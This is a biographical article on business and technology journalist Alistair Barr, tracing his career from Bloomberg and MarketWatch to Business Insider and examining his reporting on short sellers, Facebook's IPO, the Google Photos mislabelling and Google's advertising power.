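# Alistair Barr: a career in business and technology journalism

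## Barr's posts and roles, from Kiplinger's to Business Insider

Alistair Barr is a British-born journalist who began covering finance in the late 1990s and later covered the technology industry. He wrote about hedge funds, banks and stock markets for Bloomberg News and MarketWatch, and about Amazon, Google and other technology companies for Reuters, USA Today and The Wall Street Journal. In 2016 he moved into editing, at Bloomberg and later at Business Insider, an online business publication. In 2025 he took on a weekly newsletter there while remaining an editor.

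Most of the dates for Barr's career come from Talking Biz News, a website about the business press. Chris Roush posts hiring notices there, often with the memo an editor sent to staff about a new colleague or a promotion. These memos are good evidence for titles, start dates and who reports to whom, since the staff who received them would have spotted a mistake. Their praise is poor evidence of how good a journalist is, because an editor announcing a hire has every reason to be complimentary.

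### Finance: Kiplinger's, Bloomberg and MarketWatch

Barr began at Kiplinger's Personal Finance, a US magazine about household money. Roush (2013) gives the fullest account of his early jobs in *USAToday hires tech reporter Barr*, but does not date the Kiplinger's job. Barr presumably left by 1998, when, according to Adweek's *USA Today Adds Alistair Barr*, he started as a reporter at Bloomberg News.

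At Bloomberg, Barr covered hedge funds in Europe, mergers among stock exchanges, and European share markets. (Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and many bet on prices falling as well as rising.) He also gave live market updates on Bloomberg Television several times a week, and chaired and spoke at two of the company's hedge fund conferences, in London and Paris.

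Barr then moved to MarketWatch, a financial news website, where he continued to cover hedge funds and added banking and insurance. According to Roush, he wrote breaking news and features, interviewed people on video and produced video reports. While there, he won a 2007 Gerald Loeb Award, a US prize for business journalism, for his coverage of short selling, the practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall.

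Adweek and Roush both reported Barr's later move to USA Today and described his earlier jobs. Adweek dated his time at Bloomberg from 1998 to 2003 and at MarketWatch from 2004 to 2011, while Roush gave four and a half years at Bloomberg and seven at MarketWatch. The accounts are consistent, but together they imply a gap. A job of four and a half years that began in 1998 would have ended by about the middle of 2003, and Barr did not start at MarketWatch until 2004. Neither account covers the months between, and the gap may have been shorter if Roush rounded the Bloomberg figure.

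### Technology companies: Reuters, USA Today and The Wall Street Journal

In 2011 Barr joined the news agency Reuters in San Francisco. Roush called him a "tech reporter" and Adweek called him an "e-commerce reporter". Both titles fit his beat, which Roush listed as Amazon, eBay, PayPal, the discount-voucher company Groupon and its rivals, and venture-backed online shops such as Gilt Groupe.

This list was Barr's beat, the newsroom word for the company or subject that a reporter covers continuously. A finance beat tends to be a whole field, like hedge funds. A technology beat is often a handful of companies, sometimes just one, and the reporter has to know them well enough to learn things they have not announced. Talking Biz News' *Barstow, Grow are co-Business Journalists of the Year* describes the standard as good sources both inside and outside the company, and stories that do not come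 ready-made from its publicists. Such reporting can produce a scoop, a story that one news organisation publishes before any other. Barr's scoops at Reuters on Facebook's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, made him a Loeb finalist in 2013. He was still writing about shares, his earlier subject, but now those of a technology company.

USA Today hired Barr that summer. He announced on Twitter that he would start on 26 August 2013, which is consistent with Adweek's "next Monday". Adweek reported that his title was senior technology reporter. He worked in the San Francisco bureau under Jon Swartz, who ran both the bureau and the technology team. David Callaway, the paper's editor, told Roush that technology was an area the paper was investing in and that he was trying to get more resources into the bureaus.

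On 10 February 2014 Jonathan Krim, technology editor of The Wall Street Journal, told his staff that Barr would join them the following month (Roush, 2014, *WSJ hires Barr from USA Today to cover Google*). Barr's job at USA Today therefore lasted six or seven months.

The Journal already had a Google reporter, Rolfe Winkler. But Google had kept growing and had moved into fields well beyond its core business, and Krim thought no single reporter could keep up with all of it. Barr therefore became a second Google reporter, working "side by side" with Winkler. Krim did not explain how the two would divide the coverage, but he credited Barr with "a penchant for scoops".

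Barr covered Google for a little under two years, his last post purely as a reporter. By 8 March 2016, the Journal had found a permanent replacement, Jack Nicas (Roush, 2016, *WSJ names Nicas its Google reporter*). In a memo published on Talking Biz News, Jason Dean, the Journal's global technology editor, said Nicas had been filling in on Google for "the past several weeks", so Barr had probably left by February.

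### From reporter to editor at Bloomberg

Barr had gone to Bloomberg, this time as an editor in San Francisco. Brad Stone, the company's global head of technology coverage, and Tom Giles, its executive editor for technology, announced the appointment in a memo on Talking Biz News. Adweek reported the same title and city. Neither report is dated, but Roush (2021), in *Insider hires Barr as deputy tech editor*, put Barr's arrival in February 2016, which agrees with Dean's account of the vacancy at the Journal.

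An editor decides which stories are worth a reporter's time, asks what is missing from a draft, cuts and reorders it, and judges when it is fit to publish. Readers see little of this work because the byline normally names only a story's writers. The public record of Barr's work therefore gets thinner from 2016 onwards, just as his responsibilities grow.

Bloomberg's technology desk was still fairly new as a separate team. In an October 2015 memo that Roush (2015) posted, Stone wrote to staff about their "first few weeks as a separate entity" and confirmed Jillian Ward as US team leader after she had run the San Francisco technology team for nine months. Barr reported to Ward. He succeeded Reed Stevenson, who had been deputy leader of the San Francisco team since 2012 and was moving to the Asia team. Stone and Giles credited Stevenson with helping to shape coverage of the Facebook and Twitter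 share sales, diversity in Silicon Valley and the "sharing economy" of companies that let people rent out rooms or sell car rides. They called Barr only "an editor", so it is not clear whether he also became deputy leader.

Barr later became Bloomberg's Big Tech team leader. Roush described the job as managing the reporters who covered the largest US technology companies, such as Apple, Amazon and Google. No date for the promotion has been found, but it happened between February 2016 and May 2021.

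A team leader still deals with stories but, unlike a reporter, is also responsible for who joins the team, which companies they cover and whom they report to. In September 2016, for example, Ward announced that Mark Bergen was coming from the technology site Recode to cover Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her memo, which appears in Roush (2016), *Bloomberg hires Recode's Bergen to cover Google*, listed some of the stories on which Bergen had beaten Bloomberg, a record that made him a sensible choice for the beat.

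Barr still wrote some stories himself. Fortune's *Alistair Barr*, an author page, lists four Bloomberg stories with his byline between March 2019 and April 2021, two of them shared with other reporters. Treasury & Risk's *Alistair Barr* lists one more, written with Jackie Davalos and dated 22 April 2021, less than two weeks before news of his departure. The full number is likely higher, since these are only the stories that two outside publications ran. Even so, he seems to have been an editor who wrote when the news called for it, rather than a reporter covering a regular beat.

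### Business Insider: editor, then newsletter writer as well

On 4 May 2021 Roush reported that Insider, as Business Insider was then called, had hired Barr as deputy tech editor, starting in the middle of the month. On 8 March 2022 Matt Turner, editor in chief of business news, told staff that Barr was being promoted to global technology editor.

*Barr named global tech editor at Insider* (Roush, 2022) quotes a memo from Turner that is the closest thing to a job description for Barr as an editor. Turner called him "an excellent story editor, a strong manager, and a talented recruiter", and cited the coverage of Amazon, Meta and the gig economy companies as proof. Such praise is expected in a promotion notice, but it suggests that Barr's job involved managing and recruiting staff as well as editing stories.

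The memo also announced other staff changes. Monica Melton, who had been managing editor of The Plug, was joining to edit coverage of technology companies, and Leena Rao, who had worked at Fortune and TechCrunch, had become an editor on the venture capital and startups desk. The publication now had technology reporters on three continents covering startups and their investors, Big Tech, and enterprise tech (business software and services), and some wrote features. "Global" in Barr's title therefore referred to the desk's geographic spread. Alexei Oreskovic, who held the post earlier and was also West Coast bureau chief, had a similar brief. Fortune's *Alexei Oreskovic* reports that Oreskovic led a team that won several awards for technology coverage.

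A later memo about a different desk also shows how much of such a job is organisation. In December 2025 Jamie Heller, by then Business Insider's editor in chief, promoted two editors on its Innovation team. Roush (2025) reported in *Business Insider names two deputy executive editors* that one of them, Brad Davis, was to help the executive editor "shape priorities, manage workflows, and drive daily coverage and projects", duties that can keep an editor from writing under his own name for weeks.

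Barr began moving back towards regular writing in spring 2025. On 30 April Roush (2025), in *Business Insider's Barr to start tech newsletter*, announced that the global technology editor was starting a weekly newsletter on technology. The notice's biographical paragraph repeats a line from 2021 almost word for word, including the statement that Barr "has been the Big Tech team leader" at Bloomberg, a job he had left four years earlier. Heller told staff that autumn that the publication had launched a newsletter called Tech Memo, according to Roush (2025), in *Business Insider EIC Heller reflects on her first year*. She did not name its writer, but the subject and timing make it almost certainly Barr's.

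Newsletter writing differs from reporting and editing, Barr's earlier trades. A reporter's story has to stand up whoever wrote it, and an editor's contribution is mostly invisible, but a newsletter goes out on a schedule to subscribers, often in the voice of one named person. When Alex Kantrowitz, another technology reporter, started his own newsletter in 2020, he wrote that it would be "personal, a conversation between me and you, the subscribers" (quoted in Roush, 2020, *Tech reporter Kantrowitz launches Big Technology*). A newsletter inside a large newsroom has less freedom than an independent one like his, but it still puts the writer's name and judgement in front of readers every week, which Barr's work had not done since he left the Google beat.

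The San Francisco Press Club's *SFPC 2025 Journalism Awards Winners* (2025) provides other evidence of Barr's writing from the same year. It lists him and his colleague Lloyd Lee in second place for blog or commentary among large newsrooms, for "Robotaxi reality check". The category matters more here than the placing because the prize was for opinion and analysis, not news.

Barr's last confirmed title is global technology editor, as of 30 April 2025, and it is uncertain whether he still runs the technology desk in late 2026. Rao, who had arrived as a desk editor around the time of Barr's promotion, was executive editor for US technology coverage by 31 March 2026. That day Roush (2026), in *Business Insider hires two reporters to cover AI, emerging tech*, posted a memo signed by Rao and the chief news editor, Steve Russolillo. In July Heller assigned a new editor at large, Katie Roof, to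 report to Rao, according to Roush (2026) in *Business Insider hires Roof as editor at large*. Neither memo mentions Barr. Rao's promotion could mean that he had given up managing the desk to write, but a US executive editor and a global technology editor could also work alongside each other.

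## Financial reporting: short sellers and Facebook's share sale

### The MarketWatch series on short sellers

Barr won the 2007 Gerald Loeb Award for news services and online publications for his series "Who Are the Short Sellers?", as Roush (2007) reported in *Wall Street Journal wins two Loeb Awards*. The series presumably ran in 2006, as the Wall Street Journal's winning articles on backdated stock options did. MarketWatch (2007) said the series showed both the upside and the downside of short selling, which it called a "poorly covered" part of the markets. David Callaway, then MarketWatch's editor-in-chief and later the editor of USA Today, cited Barr as an example of the site's deepening analytical work.

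A short seller eventually has to buy back the borrowed shares and return them to the lender. Suppose a fund borrows 100 shares at $50 each and sells them for $5,000. If the price falls to $30, the fund buys the shares back for $3,000 and keeps $2,000, less the cost of the loan. If the price rises to $80, buying them back costs $8,000 and the fund loses $3,000. At $150 it loses $10,000, twice what it received for the shares. The most it can make is the original $5,000, and only if the shares become worthless.

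This lopsidedness makes short sellers nervous. Kiplinger's *The Long and Short of It* gives the example of an investor who usually abandons a short once the stock has risen 5%, but who would never sell a newly bought stock because it had fallen 5%. Short sellers therefore want other investors to hear bad news about a company, preferably soon. This gives them as much reason to spread false information as to uncover what the company is hiding.

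In 2006, people still disagreed about which of these short sellers were mostly doing. In August 2005 Overstock.com, a discount internet retailer, had sued the hedge fund Rocker Partners and a research firm, Gradient Analytics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Overstock Claims Hedge Fund Kept Shares Low*, the company alleged that Gradient had issued negative reports based on information from Rocker, which stood to profit if the shares fell. McLean (2007), writing in Fortune, described similar suits that soon followed from the drug maker Biovail and the Canadian insurer Fairfax Financial.

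Overstock's chief executive, Patrick Byrne, also campaigned outside the courts. He said unnamed "Sith lords" were out to ruin small American companies, and enlisted Utah's governor and legislators against short selling, The Spokesman-Review reported in June 2006. Fund managers replied that Overstock had attracted short sellers because it was performing badly. Overstock's own accounts gave them some support, as the company had said in February 2006 that it would restate more than three years of results because of errors in recording freight costs, according to The New York Sun's *Overstock.com May Seek $1 Billion From Rocker Partners*.

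The quarrel also involved the press. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, subpoenaed journalists at several news organisations, including MarketWatch's owner, Dow Jones, but later withdrew the subpoenas. *Conspiracy Theory Finds Court Forum* (Oberthur, 2006) identified one of the journalists as Herb Greenberg, a MarketWatch columnist who had criticised Overstock. The New York Sun reported that some rival hedge funds complained that journalists had helped Rocker by repeatedly running negative stories about companies it was shorting. Barr was writing about short sellers while federal regulators were investigating their dealings with reporters, including one of his colleagues.

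Part of the argument concerned "naked" short selling, in which the broker never borrows the shares it is supposed to deliver to the buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Naked Short Selling* explains that such sales, when widespread, can amount to a large portion of a company's shares and push the price down sharply. Critics called the practice illegal manipulation. The SEC had adopted Regulation SHO in 2004 to curb short-selling abuses, but Byrne complained that naked selling of Overstock's shares persisted.

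The dispute came before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 28 June 2006, in the hearing *Hedge Funds and Independent Analysts* (2006). A witness said that American markets were biased against bad news because companies suppressed it and retaliated against people who published it. Short selling, the witness argued, was one of the few ways for bad news to get into prices. Making it harder would therefore leave shares overpriced for longer, and anyone who bought them in the meantime would pay too much.

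Some of the best evidence in short sellers' defence came from trading records. *Which Shorts are Informed?* (2006) used New York Stock Exchange data from 2000 to 2004, when short sales made up more than 12.9% of trading volume. Heavily shorted stocks did worse than lightly shorted ones by a risk-adjusted average of 1.16% over the next 20 trading days, and by 1.43% over a month where institutions had done the heavy shorting. The study concluded that short sellers, on average, help to make prices accurate. These averages are much weaker evidence about any one company, because a healthy stock that a fund had talked down would also fall over 20 days, and an average can hide a few such cases.

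In March 2006 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" built a report about predatory hedge funds around Biovail's lawsuit. Two years later the SEC sued Biovail. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *60 Minutes Blows Biovail Story* (2008), this destroyed the programme's premise. The San Diego Reader reported that the SEC charged Biovail with repeatedly overstating earnings and hiding losses. The SEC also dropped its investigation of Gradient, and a judge dismissed Biovail's suit.

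The critics of naked short selling largely got their way, though. According to *Naked Short Selling*, the SEC warned during the financial crisis that the practice could make a panic worse, tightened the rules in September 2008 and all but banned it in July 2009. Barr was sensible to choose a subject with two sides, since neither turned out to be wholly right.

### The Reuters report on Facebook

By May 2012 Barr was covering e-commerce at Reuters, but the story that brought him back to the Loeb Awards was about investment banks and their clients. Facebook had just sold $16 billion of shares in its initial public offering. The price of $38 a share valued the company at $104 billion, about 21 times the revenue it had told analysts to expect for 2012, so buyers were paying mainly for future growth.

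A company going public hires banks, called underwriters, to help set a price and sell the shares. Facebook had 33 of them, led by Morgan Stanley. Before the sale, executives and bankers pitch the company to large investors on a tour called a roadshow. The banks also employ research analysts, who forecast a company's revenue and profit to help clients judge what its shares are worth. The analysts are supposed to be independent of the bankers, who want the shares to sell well. In a 2003 settlement with regulators, large banks had promised to keep the two groups apart, after biased research helped inflate the dot-com bubble.

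On 9 May, two days into the roadshow, Facebook amended its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share sale to investors. The company warned that its users were moving quickly to mobile devices, where it earned less from advertising. On 22 May, Barr, Olivia Oran and Poornima Gupta reported in a Reuters *Insight* article that Scott Devitt, Morgan Stanley's consumer internet analyst, had then cut his revenue forecasts, and that the bank had told major clients before the shares went on sale.

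Devitt cut his 2012 forecast by at least 3%, from more than $5 billion to $4.85 billion, and his second-quarter forecast by 5.4%, from about $1.175 billion to $1.111 billion. The quarterly cut was only $64 million, small for a company valued at $104 billion, but Facebook's price depended on growth, and one investor took the cut as a sign that growth was slowing. "That deceleration freaked a lot of people out," the investor said.

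The forecast cut was shocking partly because it came during the roadshow. A source at a mutual fund firm that Morgan Stanley had called had not seen that happen in ten years. Scott Sweet of the research firm IPO Boutique said analysts at banks outside an offering often change their forecasts then, but that it was very unusual for a lead underwriter's analyst to do so. Sweet's biggest hedge fund client had heard about the cut and bought the shares anyway, then sold them and went short on the first day. If that client shorted at about $38 and held the position until the following Tuesday, when the shares closed at $31, it made about $7 a share, as much as a small investor lost by buying at $38 and holding.

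The reporters therefore asked who else had been told. Institutions and major clients usually get a bank's research quickly, while retail clients often get it later. Reuters could not establish whether Morgan Stanley had called only its top clients or told others too, and the bank would not say. The bank did say that a "significant number" of the underwriters' analysts had cut their estimates after the 9 May amendment, and that its procedures complied with all applicable regulations. The reporters' sources said JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, which had smaller roles in the sale, had also revised their estimates.

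The story grew over several versions. *Morgan Stanley cut Facebook estimates just before IPO*, an early version with only Barr's byline, already reported the cut. In another early version, BusinessTech's *Morgan Stanley reduced Facebook forecasts pre-IPO*, the reporters could not yet verify Devitt's exact estimates, and Morgan Stanley had declined to comment. The fuller report added the bank's statement and the figures, which came from one unnamed person. Barr's sole byline on the early version suggests that the story began with him, although the website that ran that version may have left out other names.

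The reporters were careful about how the cut had affected the share price, saying only that two investors thought it "might have contributed" to the fall. A reprint the next day had a much stronger headline, The Fiscal Times' *How Morgan Stanley Undercut Facebook's IPO* (2012). There were other plausible causes. Fortune's *Facebook IPO blunder adds to Morgan Stanley woes* (2012) pointed to a price that was too high or an offering that was too large, and to investors who had received far more shares than they expected and dumped them on the first day. General Motors had also announced, two days before Facebook set the price, that it would suspend advertising, according to the NZ Herald.

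Barr, Oran and Gupta had not shown why so many analysts changed their minds at once. A follow-up by Barr's colleagues Oran and Damouni, *Facebook told analysts to cut forecasts before IPO*, reported that Facebook had advised the analysts to lower their numbers. Two sources told them that Morgan Stanley had advised Facebook to do this. The bank would not discuss that advice. It said it had sent the amended prospectus to all its investors, retail and institutional, though not the new forecasts, and that the underwriters had taken the lower forecasts into account in the price. If so, strong demand must have outweighed them, because Facebook raised its price range from $28–$35 to $34–$38 after the cuts and then sold at $38.

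### What Massachusetts found

On 22 May, the day of the Reuters report, regulators announced that they were looking into the sale. Fortune reported that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, was asking whether the banks had broken its rules. William Galvin, the Massachusetts secretary of the commonwealth, subpoenaed Morgan Stanley over Devitt's conversations with institutional investors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook IPO Six key dates in its debacle* quoted Galvin calling unequal treatment of investors "a recurring theme on Wall Street". The subpoena dealt with a similar subject to the Reuters report, but the news accounts do not connect the two and the eventual settlement does not mention the press, so there is no good reason to credit Barr and his colleagues with starting the case.

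Massachusetts settled with Morgan Stanley on 17 December 2012. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2012) draws on testimony, emails and a handwritten script, so it gives a much fuller account than the reporters could get from unnamed sources in May. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the facts or violations set out in the order, and no court tested them.

According to the Division, Facebook's chief financial officer had met the underwriters' analysts on 16 April and told them to expect revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $5 billion in 2012. On the evening of 7 May, the first day of the roadshow, he told a senior Morgan Stanley banker that he had become less confident. The banker suggested giving the analysts new guidance. The chief financial officer worried that this would look like keeping information from other investors, so the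 banker proposed that Facebook first amend its prospectus and then speak to the analysts based on that public filing.

Facebook filed the amendment at 5:03 p.m. on 9 May. Twelve minutes later its treasurer began telephoning the analysts from a Philadelphia hotel, starting with Morgan Stanley's. The banker had written her a script and rehearsed it with her, playing an analyst. He testified that during the calls he sat on the floor far down the hall so that he would not hear them. When investigators asked whether the treasurer had a script, he said he did not remember, but Facebook gave them the script, which was in his handwriting.

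The calls mattered because they contained numbers that the prospectus did not. The amendment disclosed that mobile use was holding back advertising, but analysts learned on the calls that second-quarter revenue would come in at the low end of the range and that full-year revenue could fall 3% to 3.5% short of the $5 billion target. The treasurer also said that the trends could last another six to nine months, while the amendment described them only for the second quarter.

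Analysts at all three leading banks then cut their forecasts. The table gives the Division's figures in billions of dollars, with each percentage calculated from that analyst's earlier forecast.

| Bank | Second quarter, before | After | Cut | Full year, before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 1.175 | 1.111 | 5.4% | 5.036 | 4.854 | 3.6% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.182 | 1.096 | 7.3% | 5.044 | 4.839 | 4.1% |
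| Goldman Sachs | 1.207 | 1.125 | 6.8% | 5.169 | 4.852 | 6.1% |

(The Division itself put Morgan Stanley's full-year cut at 3.01%, because it compared the new forecast with Facebook's $5 billion target.)

These figures support the ones that Barr, Oran and Gupta got from a single unnamed source. They also show that Morgan Stanley, the bank in the headline, made the smallest cuts of the three. After the cuts, all three analysts' estimates were below Facebook's own forecast for the quarter of about $1.14 billion, which the finance chief had given his board that day.

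The Division's legal case differed somewhat from the Reuters story, in which the reporters had asked which investors heard about the lower forecasts. The Division charged Morgan Stanley with breaking its 2003 promise to stop bankers from influencing analysts, directly or through someone else, and also with dishonest or unethical practices and a failure to supervise its staff. According to the Division, the banker had reached the analysts through Facebook's treasurer, which is much closer to what Oran and Damouni had reported. The Division did not settle which of Morgan Stanley's clients received calls about Devitt's forecast, the question Barr and his co-authors had left open.

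Galvin did object to the unequal information when he announced the settlement. He said retail investors had to interpret a vague filing while analysts received "specific numbers". However, Ken Sena, an analyst at Evercore Partners, cut his 2012 forecast by 6%, citing the 9 May amendment, the NZ Herald reported. If Sena worked from the public document alone, a careful professional could reach roughly the right forecast without a call. Few small investors would have known how to do that, and the banks' large clients did not need to work it out from the filing.

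Morgan Stanley agreed to a censure, a review of its policies and a $5 million penalty. Massachusetts had also fined Citigroup $2 million that October, after one of its junior analysts improperly disclosed confidential information before the sale. In American Banker's *Morgan Stanley Fined $5 Million by Massachusetts on Facebook IPO*, Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, called Morgan Stanley's penalty "a little bit of lunch money" and took it as a sign that other regulators might struggle to prove much against the bank. The 2003 settlement, which also involved federal regulators and other states, had cost Morgan Stanley $125 million.

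### The 2013 Loeb finalists

In May 2013 the UCLA Anderson School of Management (2013) named Reuters' "Facebook IPO Coverage" as one of five finalists for the Loeb Award in breaking news. The journalists named were Barr, John McCrank, Rodrigo Campos, Oran, Nadia Damouni, Suzanne Barlyn and Ryan Vlastelica. Gupta, who had shared the byline on the 22 May report, was not among them, so the entry evidently covered more than that story. Another finalist was The New York Times, for its coverage of the "London Whale" trading losses at JPMorgan. On 25 June the school announced that the award had gone to seven journalists at the Star Tribune, in Minneapolis, for their coverage of the resignation of Best Buy's chief executive.

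## Reporting on Amazon, Google and other technology companies

Barr reported on Facebook's share sale for Reuters, but he usually covered Amazon and other online shopping and payment companies there. He then covered technology in general for USA Today and Google for The Wall Street Journal, before moving to Bloomberg, where he edited other people's stories and wrote a few of his own. His stories from the Journal and Bloomberg include one about a product failure that dozens of reporters were pursuing and another about a pay scheme that Google's parent company would not discuss.

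### Google Photos and the "gorillas" label

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It sorted pictures by what was in them, so people could search for cats or lakes without labelling their photos first. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in Brooklyn, found that the app had made an album called "Gorillas" out of photos of him and a Black friend. He posted the evidence on Twitter.

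Barr wrote about the error that week in The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mistakenly Tags Black People as ‘Gorillas,’ Showing Limits of Algorithms* (2015). Alciné had already made the mistake public, and Android Authority's *Google apologizes for tagging black people as gorillas in Photos app* (2015) was out by 30 June. AI Incident Database's *Incident 16*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists 17 reports from that year, including Barr's. His headline was one of the few about the technology, while most were about the insult or the apology. His article opened by contrasting Google's lead in artificial intelligence with how much its computers still had to learn.

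A Google spokeswoman told the Journal that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry" about the error and that automatic labelling still needed a lot of work, according to MediaPost's *Google Photos App Faulted For Offensive Tagging*. The New York Times (2015) reported that Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, had already answered Alciné on Twitter within an hour and a half.

Such an app uses an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. Engineers at the time trained classifiers on huge numbers of labelled photographs. Whenever the program got a label wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusted its millions of internal numbers so that the right label would score higher next time. Given a new photo, the trained classifier scored each label on its list and applied the one with the highest score. Nothing in that procedure prevents the classifier from labelling a person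 as a gorilla. If a photo of a Black man scores 0.3 for "person" and 0.4 for "gorilla", the classifier applies "gorilla".

Those scores depend on the training photos. Suppose only 2 in every 100 pictures of people show someone with dark skin. A classifier that gets both of those wrong and the other 98 right is still 98% accurate on people, so engineers who check only the overall figure can easily miss the problem. Ordinary training also counts all wrong labels as equally bad, so mistaking a man for a gorilla is treated as no worse than mistaking a dog for a horse, which Digital Trends noted Google Photos had been doing in May.

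The error seems to have occurred because Google trained the feature on too few photos of Black people. Two former Google employees who worked on the technology said so in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), adding that Google had not asked enough of its staff to try the feature before releasing it. This is the best evidence available, though it comes from two unnamed people eight years after the event. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists other possible causes of such errors, including racist labelling by the people who prepare the training photos, and argues that nobody can settle the cause without an independent audit.

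Wider testing might have caught the mistake, but only if someone had uploaded the right kind of picture. In October 2015, *FairTest*, a research paper about finding unfair results in software, used the Photos case as an example of a bug that is hard to foresee. A classifier with many labels can go wrong in many ways, and its makers will not think to check most of them.

As an immediate fix, Google removed the "gorilla" label and stopped people searching for it. In 2015, The New York Times described this fix as temporary. Zunger also promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces and on words the software should use carefully when labelling photos of people.

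Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) showed that the temporary measure was still in place. Reporters loaded 40,000 images into the app and searched for animals. It found pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words.

The block appeared to be wider by 2023, when The New York Times tested Google Photos with a much smaller set of 44 images. Searches for baboons and orangutans now failed too, and lemurs were the only primates the app could still find. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not "outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo search had the same limitation.

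When the Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool separate from Google Photos that searches the web with a picture, Lens did not name the animal but did return photos of other gorillas. The software could evidently match the animal, but Google chose not to let it use the word. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label "at least for a while", arguing that few people need to find a gorilla and that the insult does real damage. But the block hid the error and did not fix it. Years later, according to a former employee, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and the company had to rush to fix the problem before customers got the feature.

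Google has since changed the search in Photos. In November 2025, *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) announced that more people would get Ask Photos, which lets users ask complex questions about their photos, so the 2023 results may be out of date.

### Pay at Google's self-driving car project

Barr's next big Google story, which relied on inside sources, came in February 2017, a year after he had become an editor at Bloomberg. He and Mark Bergen, who covered Google, reported that one reason people were leaving Google's self-driving car project was that it had paid some of them so much that they no longer needed the job. The Independent carried the story without a byline, but the Business Standard version names both reporters (Barr and Bergen, in *One reason staffers quit Google's car project?*).

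Google had set up the pay scheme in 2010 to tie the engineers' rewards to the car project rather than to the advertising business, which would have made money whatever they did. On top of their salaries, some received bonuses and a stake in the project, which Google held in a special entity. After several years the company multiplied these awards by a figure based on the project's latest valuation and paid out some or all of the result.

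One person told the reporters that a colleague's awards from four years were multiplied by 16 in late 2015. At that rate, $200,000 in awards would have become $3.2 million. Two people called the result "F-you money".

Google's pay scheme was meant to keep people on the project, but it made leaving easier because it paid out too early. Payouts grew as the project passed milestones, while its real goal, a commercial service using fully driverless cars, was still years away. Google was therefore paying people fortunes midway through the work, just as rivals were trying to hire them and some wanted to start their own companies.

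Nearly all of this came from unnamed people, but the reporters also linked it to a public statement. On an earnings call in early 2016, Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had said that quarterly operating expenses were up 14% to $6.6 billion. She attributed this mainly to research and development, particularly "project milestones in Other Bets", Alphabet's name for its businesses outside Google. One of the reporters' sources said she meant the car payouts. The increase was about $800 million, but Porat did not say how much of it came from the milestones, and Barr and Bergen did not claim to know the cost of the payouts.

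They were also careful not to attribute the departures to money alone. Their sources mentioned slow progress and doubts about the project's new leader, John Krafcik. Chris Urmson, who had led the project before him, left in August 2016 and was working on a startup. Other early members founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought, and Bryan Salesky's Argo AI had just received $1 billion from Ford. People with opportunities like these might have left even without the payouts. The story doesn't compare departures among those who received the most with departures among colleagues who received little, so the effect of the payouts can't be separated from the other causes. The Business Standard headline described the payouts as "one reason" people left, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

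Alphabet declined to comment. Urmson and Salesky did not respond, nor did Sebastian Thrun, who had started the project and helped design the scheme. Alphabet had already dealt with the problem in December 2016, when it turned the project into a separate business, Waymo, and replaced the scheme with one pay structure for all employees. The article, published two months later, explained that change.

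### Companies that pay for their own names

On 8 March 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, proposed breaking up Google, Facebook and Amazon. The same day Barr and Gerrit De Vynck published a story about Google's power over companies that want to be found through its search engine (Barr and De Vynck (2019), in *Google’s Branded Keyword, Search Dominance Leave Companies at Mercy of the Tech*). Google sells ads that appear when someone searches for a particular word, including a company's name. Rivals may bid for that name, so many companies end up buying ads on their own names.

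An invented example shows why this annoys them. Suppose 100 people search for Lyft, the ride-hailing company, and all of them want Lyft. With no ads on the page, they click the free link and Lyft pays nothing. Then Uber buys an ad above that link, and 10 of the 100 click on it. Lyft can get those 10 back by buying the top ad, but many of the other 90 will now click on Lyft's ad too, because it comes first. If 70 people click at $1 each, Lyft has paid $70 to keep 10 customers.

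The reporters searched for "Lyft" on a Google phone and saw an ad from Lyft, with one from Uber directly beneath it. On phones the ads sit above the free results, whereas on desktop computers they had appeared at the side, so the move to phones made them harder to avoid.

Lyft spent $92.4 million on Google advertising in 2018, more than twice as much as in 2016. That figure covers all of its Google ads, and the story does not say how much went on Lyft's own name. Joey Levin, chief executive of the internet company IAC, said it was impossible to run a business without advertising on Google. IAC was spending about $350 million a quarter on advertising, much of it with Google, so Levin knew the subject well but also had an interest in cheaper ads.

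The most useful evidence came from companies that had tried to stop buying ads on their own names. Mike Lindell, chief executive of the online bedding seller MyPillow, said that when his company gave up these ads, other sellers immediately took the space, some with imitations. MyPillow then had to bid more to get back in. *Google Search Dominance Has Businesses Paying for Their Name* (Barr and De Vynck, 2019), a longer version of the story, quoted an interviewee named Ballard, who said such tests usually reduced traffic, including traffic from the free links. But the size of the fall varied, and a famous company with an unusual name would still get visitors without paying. This weakens the story's opening claim that doing business without Google ads is almost impossible, which may be nearly true of a small firm with a forgettable name but much less true of a well-known one.

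A Google spokesman replied that limits on such ads would restrict competition and make it harder for people to compare products and prices. That is a fair defence of Uber's ad, since someone looking for Lyft may be glad to find a cheaper ride, but a poor one of an ad that leads someone looking for a MyPillow to a knock-off. Google also said that it never took payment for placement in its free results, though the advertisers were not complaining about those.

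Courts had not resolved whether Google could legally sell trademarks as search terms. American Airlines and Rosetta Stone, which sells language courses, had both sued Google for selling theirs. Rosetta Stone lost at first, got the case revived on appeal and then settled for an undisclosed sum.

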